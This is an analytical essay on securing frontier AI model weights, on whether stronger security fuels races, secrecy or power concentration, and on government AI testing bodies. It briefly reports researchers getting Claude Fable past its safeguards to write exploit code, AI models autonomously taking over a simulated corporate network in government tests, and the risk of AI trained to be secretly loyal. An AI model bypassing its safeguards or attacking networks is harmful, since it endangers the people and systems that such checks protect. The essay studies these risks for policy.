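Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, half-jokingly calls people "security doomers" if they think that stopping state attackers is impossible or would slow research too much to be worth it. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage (2025) takes their case seriously. Attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once. Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. Ladish's examples include the theft of plans for the F-35 fighter and of 22 million US government personnel records, both of which the government badly wanted to protect.

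The harm to the company may be the bigger obstacle. Brundage says no company could accept measures that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a competitor. Safety research would suffer too, because much of it consists of experiments on the newest models, and strict security limits who can run those experiments.

Brundage proposes narrowing what has to be protected. Frontier weights take up terabytes, and hardly anyone, even inside the company, needs to read the file directly. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and a data centre limits outgoing data to 20 gigabytes a day, smuggling out the whole file would take 100 days, giving guards plenty of time to notice.

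Limiting outgoing data is harder for a popular service. If 500 million people each receive 4 kilobytes of text a day, or several hundred words, the company sends out 2 terabytes daily, as much data as the weights contain. A single limit on the total would be useless, so the company would have to limit each machine or check that outgoing data is ordinary text. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they would fail and severely disrupt normal work.

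The experts disagreed just as much about the top levels in general. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Brundage also points out that nuclear weapons and the most valuable cryptographic keys have stayed fairly secure while remaining usable. The keys are the better comparison because people depend on them constantly. But a key is tiny and has one narrow use, whereas thousands of staff and millions of customers want to use a frontier model in different ways.

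Even if SL5 is possible, it may come late. In a talk in early 2024, Ladish said, based on RAND's earlier work, that the research might take five years. Five years from the talk is early 2029, later than Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated software engineering. Ladish also guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, and expected ordinary commercial incentives to get companies to SL3 and perhaps SL4, but no further.

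That is a better reason to start early than to give up. The pessimists are persuasive about SL5, but each lower level still keeps out a large group of attackers, and Karnofsky also considered partial success in security worthwhile. Brundage wants governments and companies to share the cost of research, especially on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it. Many of RAND's experts independently named confidential computing as the next step.

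### How much of a head start theft gives

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models limit what a theft is worth. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared them with closed models on an index of test scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

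A more useful figure for a thief is 64 days, the time between the release of Fable 5.1 and the publication of Kimi's weights. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day would have had just over two months before a model with the same score was free. More generally,

head start = b + G − s,

where b is how long before release the theft happens, G is the time from release until an equally good open-weight model appears, and s is the time the thief needs to get the model running. A thief who took Fable 5.1 a month before release and needed two weeks to set it up would have had 30 + 64 − 14 = 80 days.

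Other evidence suggests a longer head start:

- *How far behind are open models?* (2026) found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the private figure may be closer to the truth.
- In hacking, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI.
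- Developers have models before they release them. OpenAI was already testing Astra internally when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared in August, describing it as an upcoming model.

Weight security therefore delays the spread of a given ability by between two months and most of a year. The delay is useful if people act during it, for example by repairing software. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM-5.3, which anyone can now use without stealing it, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users.

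A lead of the same length could matter much more later. If AI made research three times as fast, a three-month lead would equal nine months of progress at today's pace. And if the Chinese developers behind the best open-weight models stopped publishing them, a stolen model would stay ahead of the free ones for much longer.

### What AI hackers mean for defenders

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its hardest hacking test so far, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models took over the network without human help, even though it had stronger defences than earlier tests and, unlike them, no planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed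 every time (Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were on duty, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier outside evaluation, found that the model's attacks failed against fully hardened targets. AISI nevertheless called its own results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

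The result makes RAND's 2024 security levels harder for AI companies to maintain, because RAND matched its measures to what each kind of attacker could do at the time. If a criminal gang can get the skills of a much larger team for a few hundred dollars, defences that once met SL3 may no longer stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. This applies mainly to software attacks, and much less to bribery or physical break-ins.

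Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but says that they exploit familiar weaknesses, so basic security work still helps (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). A senior NCSC official has also warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). But frontier developers get the best models first. As long as nobody steals those models, developers can use them to attack their own networks and fix the weaknesses they find before outsiders have anything comparable.

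### Copied outputs and leaked methods

A rival can also obtain much of a model's ability without touching the weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, because the company sells the answers. The company can limit how much each account may ask, but strict limits annoy paying customers, and a determined rival can open more accounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in 2026 testimony that hostile distillation was increasing.

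Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate the effect of distillation. Even if the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by distilling OpenAI's o1, which nobody had conclusively shown, R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models on various tests. A distilled copy may be good enough for some purposes but not others, so some attackers will still want the original.

Research methods are harder to protect than weights because an engineer can remember an important idea, explain it in a sentence or two, and take it to the next employer. Brundage suspects that guarding most such secrets would cost too much. A method can also stay useful after the model it produced is obsolete, but only to someone with the chips to train on. A criminal gang can do little with a method and would much rather have the weights, but a state with large data centres could use the method to train its own models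 even if the weights are never stolen.

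## Whether stronger security worsens races, secrecy and concentrated power

Most people who worry about AI want frontier developers to protect their models better. The few who object usually grant that better security would stop thieves, but they worry that rivals might then race harder, dangerous systems might stay hidden from the public, and one company or government might end up with a model that nobody else can match.

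### A prize worth racing for

In *Hot Take*, a post on an effective altruism forum, Peter Jordan suspects that every improvement in security makes racing more attractive. He reasons from two extreme cases, with the real world somewhere between them. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and only a philanthropist would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI (AI that matches the best people at nearly all mental work) could dominate everyone else, so everyone would have a strong reason to invest and race.

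A little algebra shows why. Suppose two states compete. Having AGI alone is worth W to a state, lacking it while the rival has it is worth L, and both having it is worth E to each. If the loser steals the winner's model with probability q, the winner can expect (1 − q)W + qE and the loser (1 − q)L + qE. The difference is what they are racing for:

stakes = (1 − q)(W − L).

With invented values of 10 for W and −10 for L, security that cuts the chance of successful theft from 80% to 20% raises the stakes of winning fourfold, from 4 to 16.

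But a state's willingness to rush also depends on how much rushing improves its chances of winning. If rushing adds d to the probability of winning, it is worth d × (1 − q)(W − L). Two evenly matched states might each gain 20 percentage points by rushing, while a state far ahead might gain only 2. Rushing is then worth 0.8 to each evenly matched state when theft is easy and 3.2 when it is hard, but only 0.32 to the state far ahead even when theft is hard.

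Security can widen a leader's lead, because rivals that can't steal its work have to do it themselves. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make this point in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A leader with weak security has to discount its lead for the chance of theft, so strong security makes the lead effectively longer, which they think probably reduces racing. Security can therefore either increase or reduce racing, and Jordan's story is most convincing when the rivals would be nearly level even without theft.

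Jordan also noticed a problem with the investment argument. If weak security put investors off, nobody should be funding AGI at current levels of protection, yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest round. Jordan couldn't explain this, but one possible reason is that thieves can't easily take a company's customers. A foreign intelligence agency is unlikely to sell subscriptions to American businesses, and anyone who tried would need enormous computing power. Investors also keep funding closed models even though free ones catch up within months. Commercial investment therefore doesn't seem very sensitive to theft, and better security would probably not raise it much. Governments that want a military advantage could react more strongly, because theft by a rival state would destroy the advantage they were paying for.

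Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, starts from almost the same premise as Jordan. In the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*, he warns that without secure weights, "we're just building AGI for the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), and he sees this as an urgent reason for security. Jordan's argument implies that the same fact could make governments less eager to build AGI at all.

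### Theft as a way of checking on rivals

The most detailed argument about racing is in a LessWrong thread. A grantmaker posting as tlevin suggested that policy on catastrophic AI risk might come down to two requirements for any model that could dramatically speed up research: the public should know about it, and nobody should be able to steal it. Theft would leave several developers under pressure to rush.

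Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, questioned the requirement to prevent theft. If a state can't steal its rival's best model, it has to guess how good that model is, and may fear the worst. Habryka thought the best arrangement might be for major nations to have access to each other's models, but he did not know whether better security would make races better or worse.

Habryka compared this to counting nuclear weapons. Two states may be equally strong, but if each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead, and fears this, both will invest more. Each then sees the other's investment and responds with more of its own. If they could verify that they were equally strong, both might stop.

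In reply, tlevin pointed out that inspectors don't acquire the missiles they count, whereas a spy who steals a model can use it to build the next one. Additional warheads are also worth very little to a state that already has several thousand, while a state that obtained a powerful model and didn't use it to advance might give its opponent a huge advantage. Habryka agreed that an important argument against the spread of a leading model is that it would let more countries use the model for AI research.

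Habryka also had a less important reason for tolerating theft, which is that a developer has less reason to rush if its rivals can catch up almost immediately. This is Jordan's investment argument again, and the same doubts apply.

The verification argument has some support from economics. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1, while safety improves at a fixed speed g somewhere in between. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Starting level with each other and with safety, both firms do at least as well by keeping pace with safety as by racing forever if

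λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

where λ is the effective rate of disaster under racing and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance at full speed. If that growth rate is 20% a year and safety moves at half of full speed, restraint pays once racing carries a disaster rate of 10% a year. Even then the firms may race, because over a range of risks both racing and restraint are stable outcomes.

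Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. If rivals can't see a firm's internal models until the firm deploys them, it can secretly speed up and build a larger lead before they respond. The political scientist Sarah Kreps has a similar worry about states. According to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that a long period of uncertainty about who is close to AGI raises the risk of miscalculation.

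More visibility isn't always better, though. In an earlier model, Fudenberg's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms can keep racing indefinitely when news about rivals arrives very slowly. But Clark (2026) points out in *Import AI 468* that when firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster news can discourage them from stopping early, because each would rather wait until it sees the other stop. Very fast news removes this problem.

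The firms in these models benefit from knowing what their rivals are doing, and a state could learn that without theft, through inspections or supervised access to an AI model. One commenter on LessWrong suggested giving rivals limited online access. Habryka replied that a rival couldn't easily tell whether it was using the best model or a deliberately weakened one, but that verified access would bring much of the same benefit. The verification argument therefore mostly supports building inspection methods before closing off theft, and nobody can yet be sure that those methods will be ready in time.

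### How much time security could buy

A hypothetical example from tlevin illustrates how theft could intensify a race. Developer X, a company or country, has an AI system that automates 90% of AI research. X needs about four months to train a much better system and another four to train a superintelligent one. Its rival, Y, has a fifth of the computing power, so each step would take Y about 20 months even with X's weights.

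On these central estimates X wins easily, finishing in 8 months while Y takes 40. But X is unsure how fast Y can move. In the example, X's 80% range for Y runs from 5 to 80 months, so X fears that Y could finish in 5 months. If Y can't steal the weights, it first has to build an equally good system, which would take 12 to 24 months. X can then be fairly confident of having at least 12 + 5 = 17 months. It could spend more than half its computing power on safety and use the extra time to negotiate with Y.

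The arithmetic contains a small mistake, because the range of 5 to 80 months comes from a single step and Y has to take two. If both steps took 5 months, Y would need 10 months with stolen weights and 22 without them. The gain from security would still be 12 months.

The example already assumes that training time is inversely proportional to computing power. On that assumption, if Y needs at least T months, X can divert at most

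f = 1 − 8/T

of its computing power to safety and still finish no later than Y.

| Situation | Y's shortest time (months) | Share X can divert |
|---|---|---|
| Y steals the weights, tlevin's figure | 5 | None |
| Y steals the weights, two steps | 10 | 20% |
| No theft, tlevin's figure | 17 | 53% |
| No theft, two steps | 22 | 64% |
| No theft, two steps, but Y builds its own model in 3 months | 13 | 38% |

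The last row is an addition to the example and may be closer to present conditions, because open-weight models closely follow the best closed ones. If Y could match X's model in three months, security would gain X three months rather than twelve, which is a smaller but still useful benefit.

Several other assumptions matter:

- **Y might find a shortcut that X doesn't know about.** With a fifth of the computing power, Y can finish a step in 5 months only if X could do the same step in one, and X's own range is 2 to 8 months. If both developers face the same difficulties, Y has little chance of winning even with stolen weights.
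- **X's own research goes as expected.** If each step takes X 8 months, it needs 16 months at full speed, and a 17-month window leaves almost nothing for safety.
- **X knows that its security worked.** A developer that suspects an undetected theft will plan for 5 or 10 months whatever the truth is.
- **X uses the time for safety.** This worried tlevin most. A developer working in secret might use its lead to grab power instead.

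The example shows that theft can make a leader hurry even when the thief will probably lose, but it is less convincing as an estimate of how much time security would gain. tlevin also conceded that theft matters less if reaching dangerous abilities takes much more computing power, and Habryka thought computing power was likely the more important factor.

### When strong security arrives

Another participant thought that governments will eventually insist on very strong security, so the thread should have focused on when they get it.

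Suppose an AI company with weak security develops a model that speeds up its research tenfold, and China steals it immediately. The US government then locks the company down, but China already has the model and can use it to speed up its own research. The United States has to race towards far more capable systems to stay ahead. If the security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a stronger position in negotiations.

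One possible advantage of delay is that a company might have to pause while it installed the new protections. The commenter doubted this would happen, especially if progress was fast, and thought a pause would be more useful later, once the company had transformative AI to help with safety work.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects strong security sooner or later, but Habryka didn't expect it. Habryka thought that keeping weights from a determined state while thousands of people need access to them would be an unprecedented achievement, and that by default states can steal what they want. If that is right, the argument that security worsens races is also much weaker, because security that can't stop the other state does little to raise the stakes between them.

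### Secret weights and secret capabilities

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, guessed in April 2025 that a leading company typically had a new capability for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer while they used it to build stronger systems, and he expected only a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether those systems were safe.

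Security gives such a project a respectable reason to exclude outsiders. The White House might hesitate to consult independent experts because any of them could leak information. If the president was already involved, officials might treat an employee who warned the public as a traitor. Kokotajlo cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent. It hid the atomic bomb from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

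Kokotajlo once favoured secrecy because he thought announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. As a compromise, he proposes keeping the weights from terrorists while telling the public what the best systems can do. Scientists should also be able to study the systems and criticise the company's case that they are safe. One version would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models that a company still uses only internally.

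The evaluation group METR also recommends both security and openness. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR concedes that transparency sometimes trades off against security, and that hiding a model's existence gives it some protection. It still wants companies to disclose dangerous capabilities, how they plan to limit the risks, and how they decide whether to train larger models. It compares this to how researchers report software flaws, where responsible disclosure doesn't have to be immediate.

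This approach has a long tradition in computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace it to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military system should remain safe even if the enemy knows how it works. Hiding the design can make an attack harder, but a system that depends on secrecy is fragile, and secrecy keeps out people who might find its flaws. The comparison with AI is limited because a cipher's users can change a stolen key, whereas a company can't recall a stolen model. That makes the weights more important to protect, but it isn't a reason to hide what the model can do.

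In practice the separation is hard to maintain. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by someone who had just run a months-long public risk assessment of AI companies, complains that outside evaluators have to justify in advance all the information they want to publish. A company can easily call an embarrassing finding sensitive, and an evaluator who depends on the company for access is in a weak position to object.

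Openness about capabilities can also help rivals by showing them what is possible, which may point them towards the right research and help them raise money. Wide access to a model also makes distillation easier. Kokotajlo thinks people exaggerate these drawbacks, since China will probably learn through spying what American companies are doing. But as security improves, China will learn less by spying, so public announcements will reveal more that it doesn't already know.

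However, weak security can itself be a reason for secrecy. As tlevin observed, a company that has automated nearly all the work of training AI but has terrible security has good reasons not to announce the automation, because thieves would learn what to steal. A company with secure weights can be more open. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* relies on combining security with openness. It proposes weights that even states can't steal, along with verification and public access to frontier models, as part of a deal between the United States and China that doesn't require them to trust each other.

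The risk of secrecy comes more from badly written security rules than from security itself. Limiting who can copy a file hides little from the public compared with classifying everything about a model. Disclosure laws could limit secrecy if companies and governments can't use security as a general exemption.

### A model nobody else can match

Theft spreads powerful AI to more than one owner, so preventing it could leave a single company or state in control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if a takeoff went far enough, the first project to reach AGI might become a world government in practice. It also allows for a future in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

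Security could also concentrate power by leading governments to merge AI companies. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish thinks the top level of protection probably requires government involvement, which has its own risks. Hadshar and Davidson examined the most drastic merger, into a single Western AGI project, for Forethought.

A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them with. It would also be a more tempting target, so China might attack it earlier and harder, and might speed up its own work or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A large enough project could even be harder to protect than the separate companies. If a project with 1,000 staff replaced three companies with 100 each, spies would have more people to recruit.

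Hadshar and Davidson found it unclear whether merging Western AI projects into one would make theft less likely overall. They were surer that it would concentrate power. With no Western competitor, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have worse AI. Fewer outside experts would be able to notice if someone had trained the AI to be secretly loyal to them, and the project would be closer to the government, which would make a coup easier. They tentatively concluded that a single project would do net harm, but stressed that anybody very confident in either direction was probably wrong.

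They suggest that governments could instead provide or require strong security at several companies. *AI centralization and the One Ring* likewise predicts that having several projects would relieve much of the concern about one dominant project. But a thief can choose the weakest target, so every company would need strong security. Securing several companies would also cost more in total, although research could lower the cost for everyone.

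Theft of model weights would be a poor safeguard against concentrated power. The thieves most likely to defeat good security are the intelligence agencies of powerful states, so theft would probably give the weights to a second great power without helping ordinary citizens. China having a copy would be unlikely to stop a president who planned to use AI against domestic opponents. Competing companies, courts and an informed legislature would be better safeguards, and all of them are compatible with secure weights.

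### When the sign flips

Nobody has observed how states behave when they know they can't steal a rival's best model, so these conditions rest on reasoning and hypothetical examples.

Security that stops criminals but not major states barely affects what states are racing for, what they can learn about each other, or how many of them have the best models, but it does keep models from gangs and terrorists. Habryka thinks this benefit is small compared with the danger of AI taking over, and doubts that a thief with little computing power could do much. Another commenter replied that someone who wants instructions for a biological weapon needs to run the model only briefly. Jordan also set misuse aside, but said that people mainly worried about it have a much stronger case for security. Security at this level is probably positive, unless it comes with rules that silence employees and evaluators.

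Security that stops states is riskier and could do net harm if:

- The rivals are so close that each can soon build what it can't steal. Security then raises the stakes without buying much time.
- The leader would run at full speed regardless, so that a longer lead brings no more safety work.
- Theft and spying were the only ways to check a rival's progress, and nothing replaces them.
- Governments achieve it by merging companies into one project, or by classifying what the models can do.

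People's views on stronger security also depend on which danger worries them more. tlevin conceded that if AI is unlikely to be misaligned and people are likely to use it to seize power, it would probably be better to have more AGI projects. Someone with those beliefs could welcome defences against criminals but hesitate to make one country's models impossible for any other country to obtain.

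## Technical expertise inside governments

Governments will largely determine whether better security at AI companies leads to a race, a merger or a deal with China, but few officials know much about frontier AI. Three of the five proposals compared earlier would therefore build technical capacity in governments, meaning their own staff, tools, access to models and legal powers for understanding advanced AI. Critics worry that understanding AI better may also lead governments to more harmful uses of it.

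### Three government bodies

Britain's AISI tests models, often before release, but has no direct power to regulate. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes AISI as still having plenty of influence. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director.

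Its American counterpart, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has been renamed again. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most of the events below happened under the old name. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it signs voluntary testing agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and compares American systems with those of adversaries. It must also resist foreign regulation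 that would burden American companies.

Estimates of the funding gap between the two institutes differ, mainly because sources count the American center's money differently. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan, for a total of $15 million, and says AISI gets almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply an AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also says AISI has more than three times as many staff.

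The European AI Office has much stronger legal powers. Companies that follow its Code of Practice write a detailed account of how they manage risks and a report on each model, and send some of this material to the office. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, also lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

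Governments find it harder to hire technical staff than to obtain regulatory powers. Winter and Bullock report that both the EU and the US struggle to fill important AI jobs, because private companies can pay many times a government salary. American hiring procedures are outdated, and European ones are slow and subject to political pressure to balance nationalities.

### From noticing a danger to acting on it

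Expertise can lower risk if officials notice a danger, judge its seriousness correctly, and have a proportionate response ready. Failure at any step can make the others useless. Suppose officials notice 80% of serious dangers, judge 80% of those correctly, and have a proportionate response for 25% of that group. They would then handle 16% of serious dangers well (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.25). Noticing every danger would raise this only to 20%, while doubling the share with a proportionate response would raise it to 32%. A government that can only ban a model or do nothing may therefore gain little from hiring more testers.

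Experts can also recognise a false alarm. Winter and Bullock expect a better-informed government to be less heavy-handed in an emergency, which would benefit AI companies as well as the public.

They argue for starting now because they assume institutions take years to build. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share the results, and draft legal powers flexible enough for a technology that keeps changing. A government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will, they think, probably have missed its chance to act proportionately. They add that institutions are bad at noticing exponential growth. The International Energy Agency, for example, spent over a decade predicting that solar power's growth would level off, while it kept growing by about 25% a year. They want governments to hire more experts than they need today and to keep a reserve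 corps of private specialists for emergencies.

AISI's experience offers some support for building expertise early. Britain began setting up the institute in 2023, so AISI had an experienced team when Anthropic produced its first Mythos model in the spring of 2026. In April, AISI showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, and other countries wanted to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A government that had started hiring that month would have had nobody to run the test.

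### What a 5% chance of benefit justifies

Winter and Bullock's 5% argument leaves out the chance of harm. They say the expected benefit would justify the cost "a thousand times over", which is precise enough to calculate how much risk of harm would cancel the benefit.

Take a programme that costs $100 million. For its expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, or $100 billion, success has to be worth $2 trillion. Now let h be the chance that the programme backfires and does $2 trillion of harm. In billions of dollars,

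expected net value = 0.05 × 2,000 − h × 2,000 − 0.1.

| Chance of harm | Expected net value |
|---|---|
| 0% | $99.9 billion |
| 1% | $79.9 billion |
| 4% | $19.9 billion |
| 5% | −$0.1 billion |
| 10% | −$100.1 billion |

The programme's cost barely affects any row, so Winter and Bullock are right that governments shouldn't worry much about the money. The chance of harm matters far more. If the possible harm were twice as large as the possible benefit, a 2.5% chance of it would cancel the gain.

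The same arithmetic justifies spending heavily on safeguards. Cutting the chance of harm by one percentage point is worth $20 billion here, 200 times the programme's total cost.

None of this refutes Winter and Bullock, who make their claim only for measures that already seem likely to do more good than harm. They can imagine a government agency's skill at safety evaluations contributing to a bad outcome, but think it "quite unlikely". If the chance of benefit were only 5%, though, "quite unlikely" would not be reassuring enough. The argument for near-unlimited spending needs either a much better chance of success or good reasons to dismiss the backfire stories.

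### The controls on Mythos and Fable

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was for trusted organisations working on cyberdefence. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

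The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including its own older Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that a coalition of leading security experts also argued that weaker models had the same problem.

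If they were right, the controls withheld very little from attackers and took a useful tool away from defenders. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, was among the organisations that lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The government let around 100 organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

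CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown. According to Transformer, the testing had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among people close to the president. They included former AI czar David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently had less influence, although his department formally made the decision.

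CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Their assessment may have helped end the controls, but Transformer credits pressure from Bessent and Wiles. There is no sign that CAISI's expertise enabled the ban, but it didn't prevent the ban either. If its researchers already thought well of the original safeguards in early June, they might have advised against a ban, but nobody has published their advice.

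The episode also affected other companies. After talking to officials, OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners, and said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default. CAISI was again only peripherally involved.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic argues that the designation was retaliation for its refusal to relax limits on certain military uses of its models. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the designation, along with a later order to end all government use of Anthropic's products. The government appealed, and the case was still pending in June.

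Winter and Bullock write that the government appears to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. They add that people might want the government to have the same powers in a real emergency. Because the dispute was about contract terms, officials needed little understanding of AI to start it. It therefore gives little support to the claim that expertise leads to coercion, though it is good evidence that a government can coerce an AI company without much expertise.

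### Civilian expertise and the military

Capacity built for safety could also serve the armed forces. Testing how well a model can break into networks also shows how useful it would be as a weapon. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) describes how a June 2 executive order made part of this work secret. The order directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

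The NSA, however, already had world-class hackers and was using Mythos. A civilian institute with a budget of $10 million or $15 million a year can add only a little to that. If CAISI closed, intelligence agencies would keep testing models, and the public would probably learn even less about the results. The shift towards classified work is a better argument for protecting civilian testers than for not hiring them.

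A government could also use AI against its own citizens, for instance to monitor them or punish opponents. Winter and Bullock suggest a law under which officials may use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Somebody would have to test whether a system refuses such orders, so this safeguard also needs technical capacity.

### Does understanding AI make governments race?

Impressive test results might convince officials that AI is too important to leave to private companies. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would stop private work on transformative AI and spend trillions of dollars on a government project, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028. Winter and Bullock reply that a government is more likely to take such a drastic step if it recognises the danger late and has prepared no alternatives.

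Experts can also help a government compete. The American center's mandate includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. In his letter, Senator Budd praises the center for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models. In June the administration reportedly told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, but the center has since released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, one of Kimi K3. This suggests that the pause applies less strictly to foreign models. If a safety institute mainly publishes the weaknesses of rival countries' models, it has partly become a tool for competition.

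But such findings could also calm a race. States that can't see how good their rivals' models are may fear the worst, as Habryka argued about theft, and reliable tests can correct this. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, for example, found that it trailed the leading American models in hacking ability, according to UK AISI. But a government that already wants to dominate would see the same result as a lead worth defending. That aim came from politicians, and there is little evidence that the experts gave them the idea.

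### Capture and the seal of approval

Industry has several ways to influence its testers. The American center is officially industry's main point of contact in government. It relies on voluntary agreements, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. After the June controls, Anthropic promised to give government partners earlier access to its models, assign staff to work beside government testers, and provide computing power for government tests and research. These measures would improve testing but also make the testers more dependent on the company.

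A company can also withdraw access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and that their findings had led it to change its defences. A year later, Anthropic reportedly kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. Whatever the reason, AISI couldn't insist on access, and it lost the chance to find problems in time for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

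A tester in that position has a reason to be lenient, but AISI doesn't seem to have been. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found. Neither lists any from CAISI, which may have found fewer or reported them privately.

The American case is closer to a seal of approval. Anthropic announced CAISI's favourable opinion of its safeguards in the same month that the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Readers had only the company's one-sentence summary, with no government report to check it against. The opinion may well have been accurate and fairly summarised, but a company that left out the criticisms would have benefited just as much.

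The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators independently, so that companies would no longer choose who examines them. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but it wouldn't settle how far anyone can trust the tests themselves.

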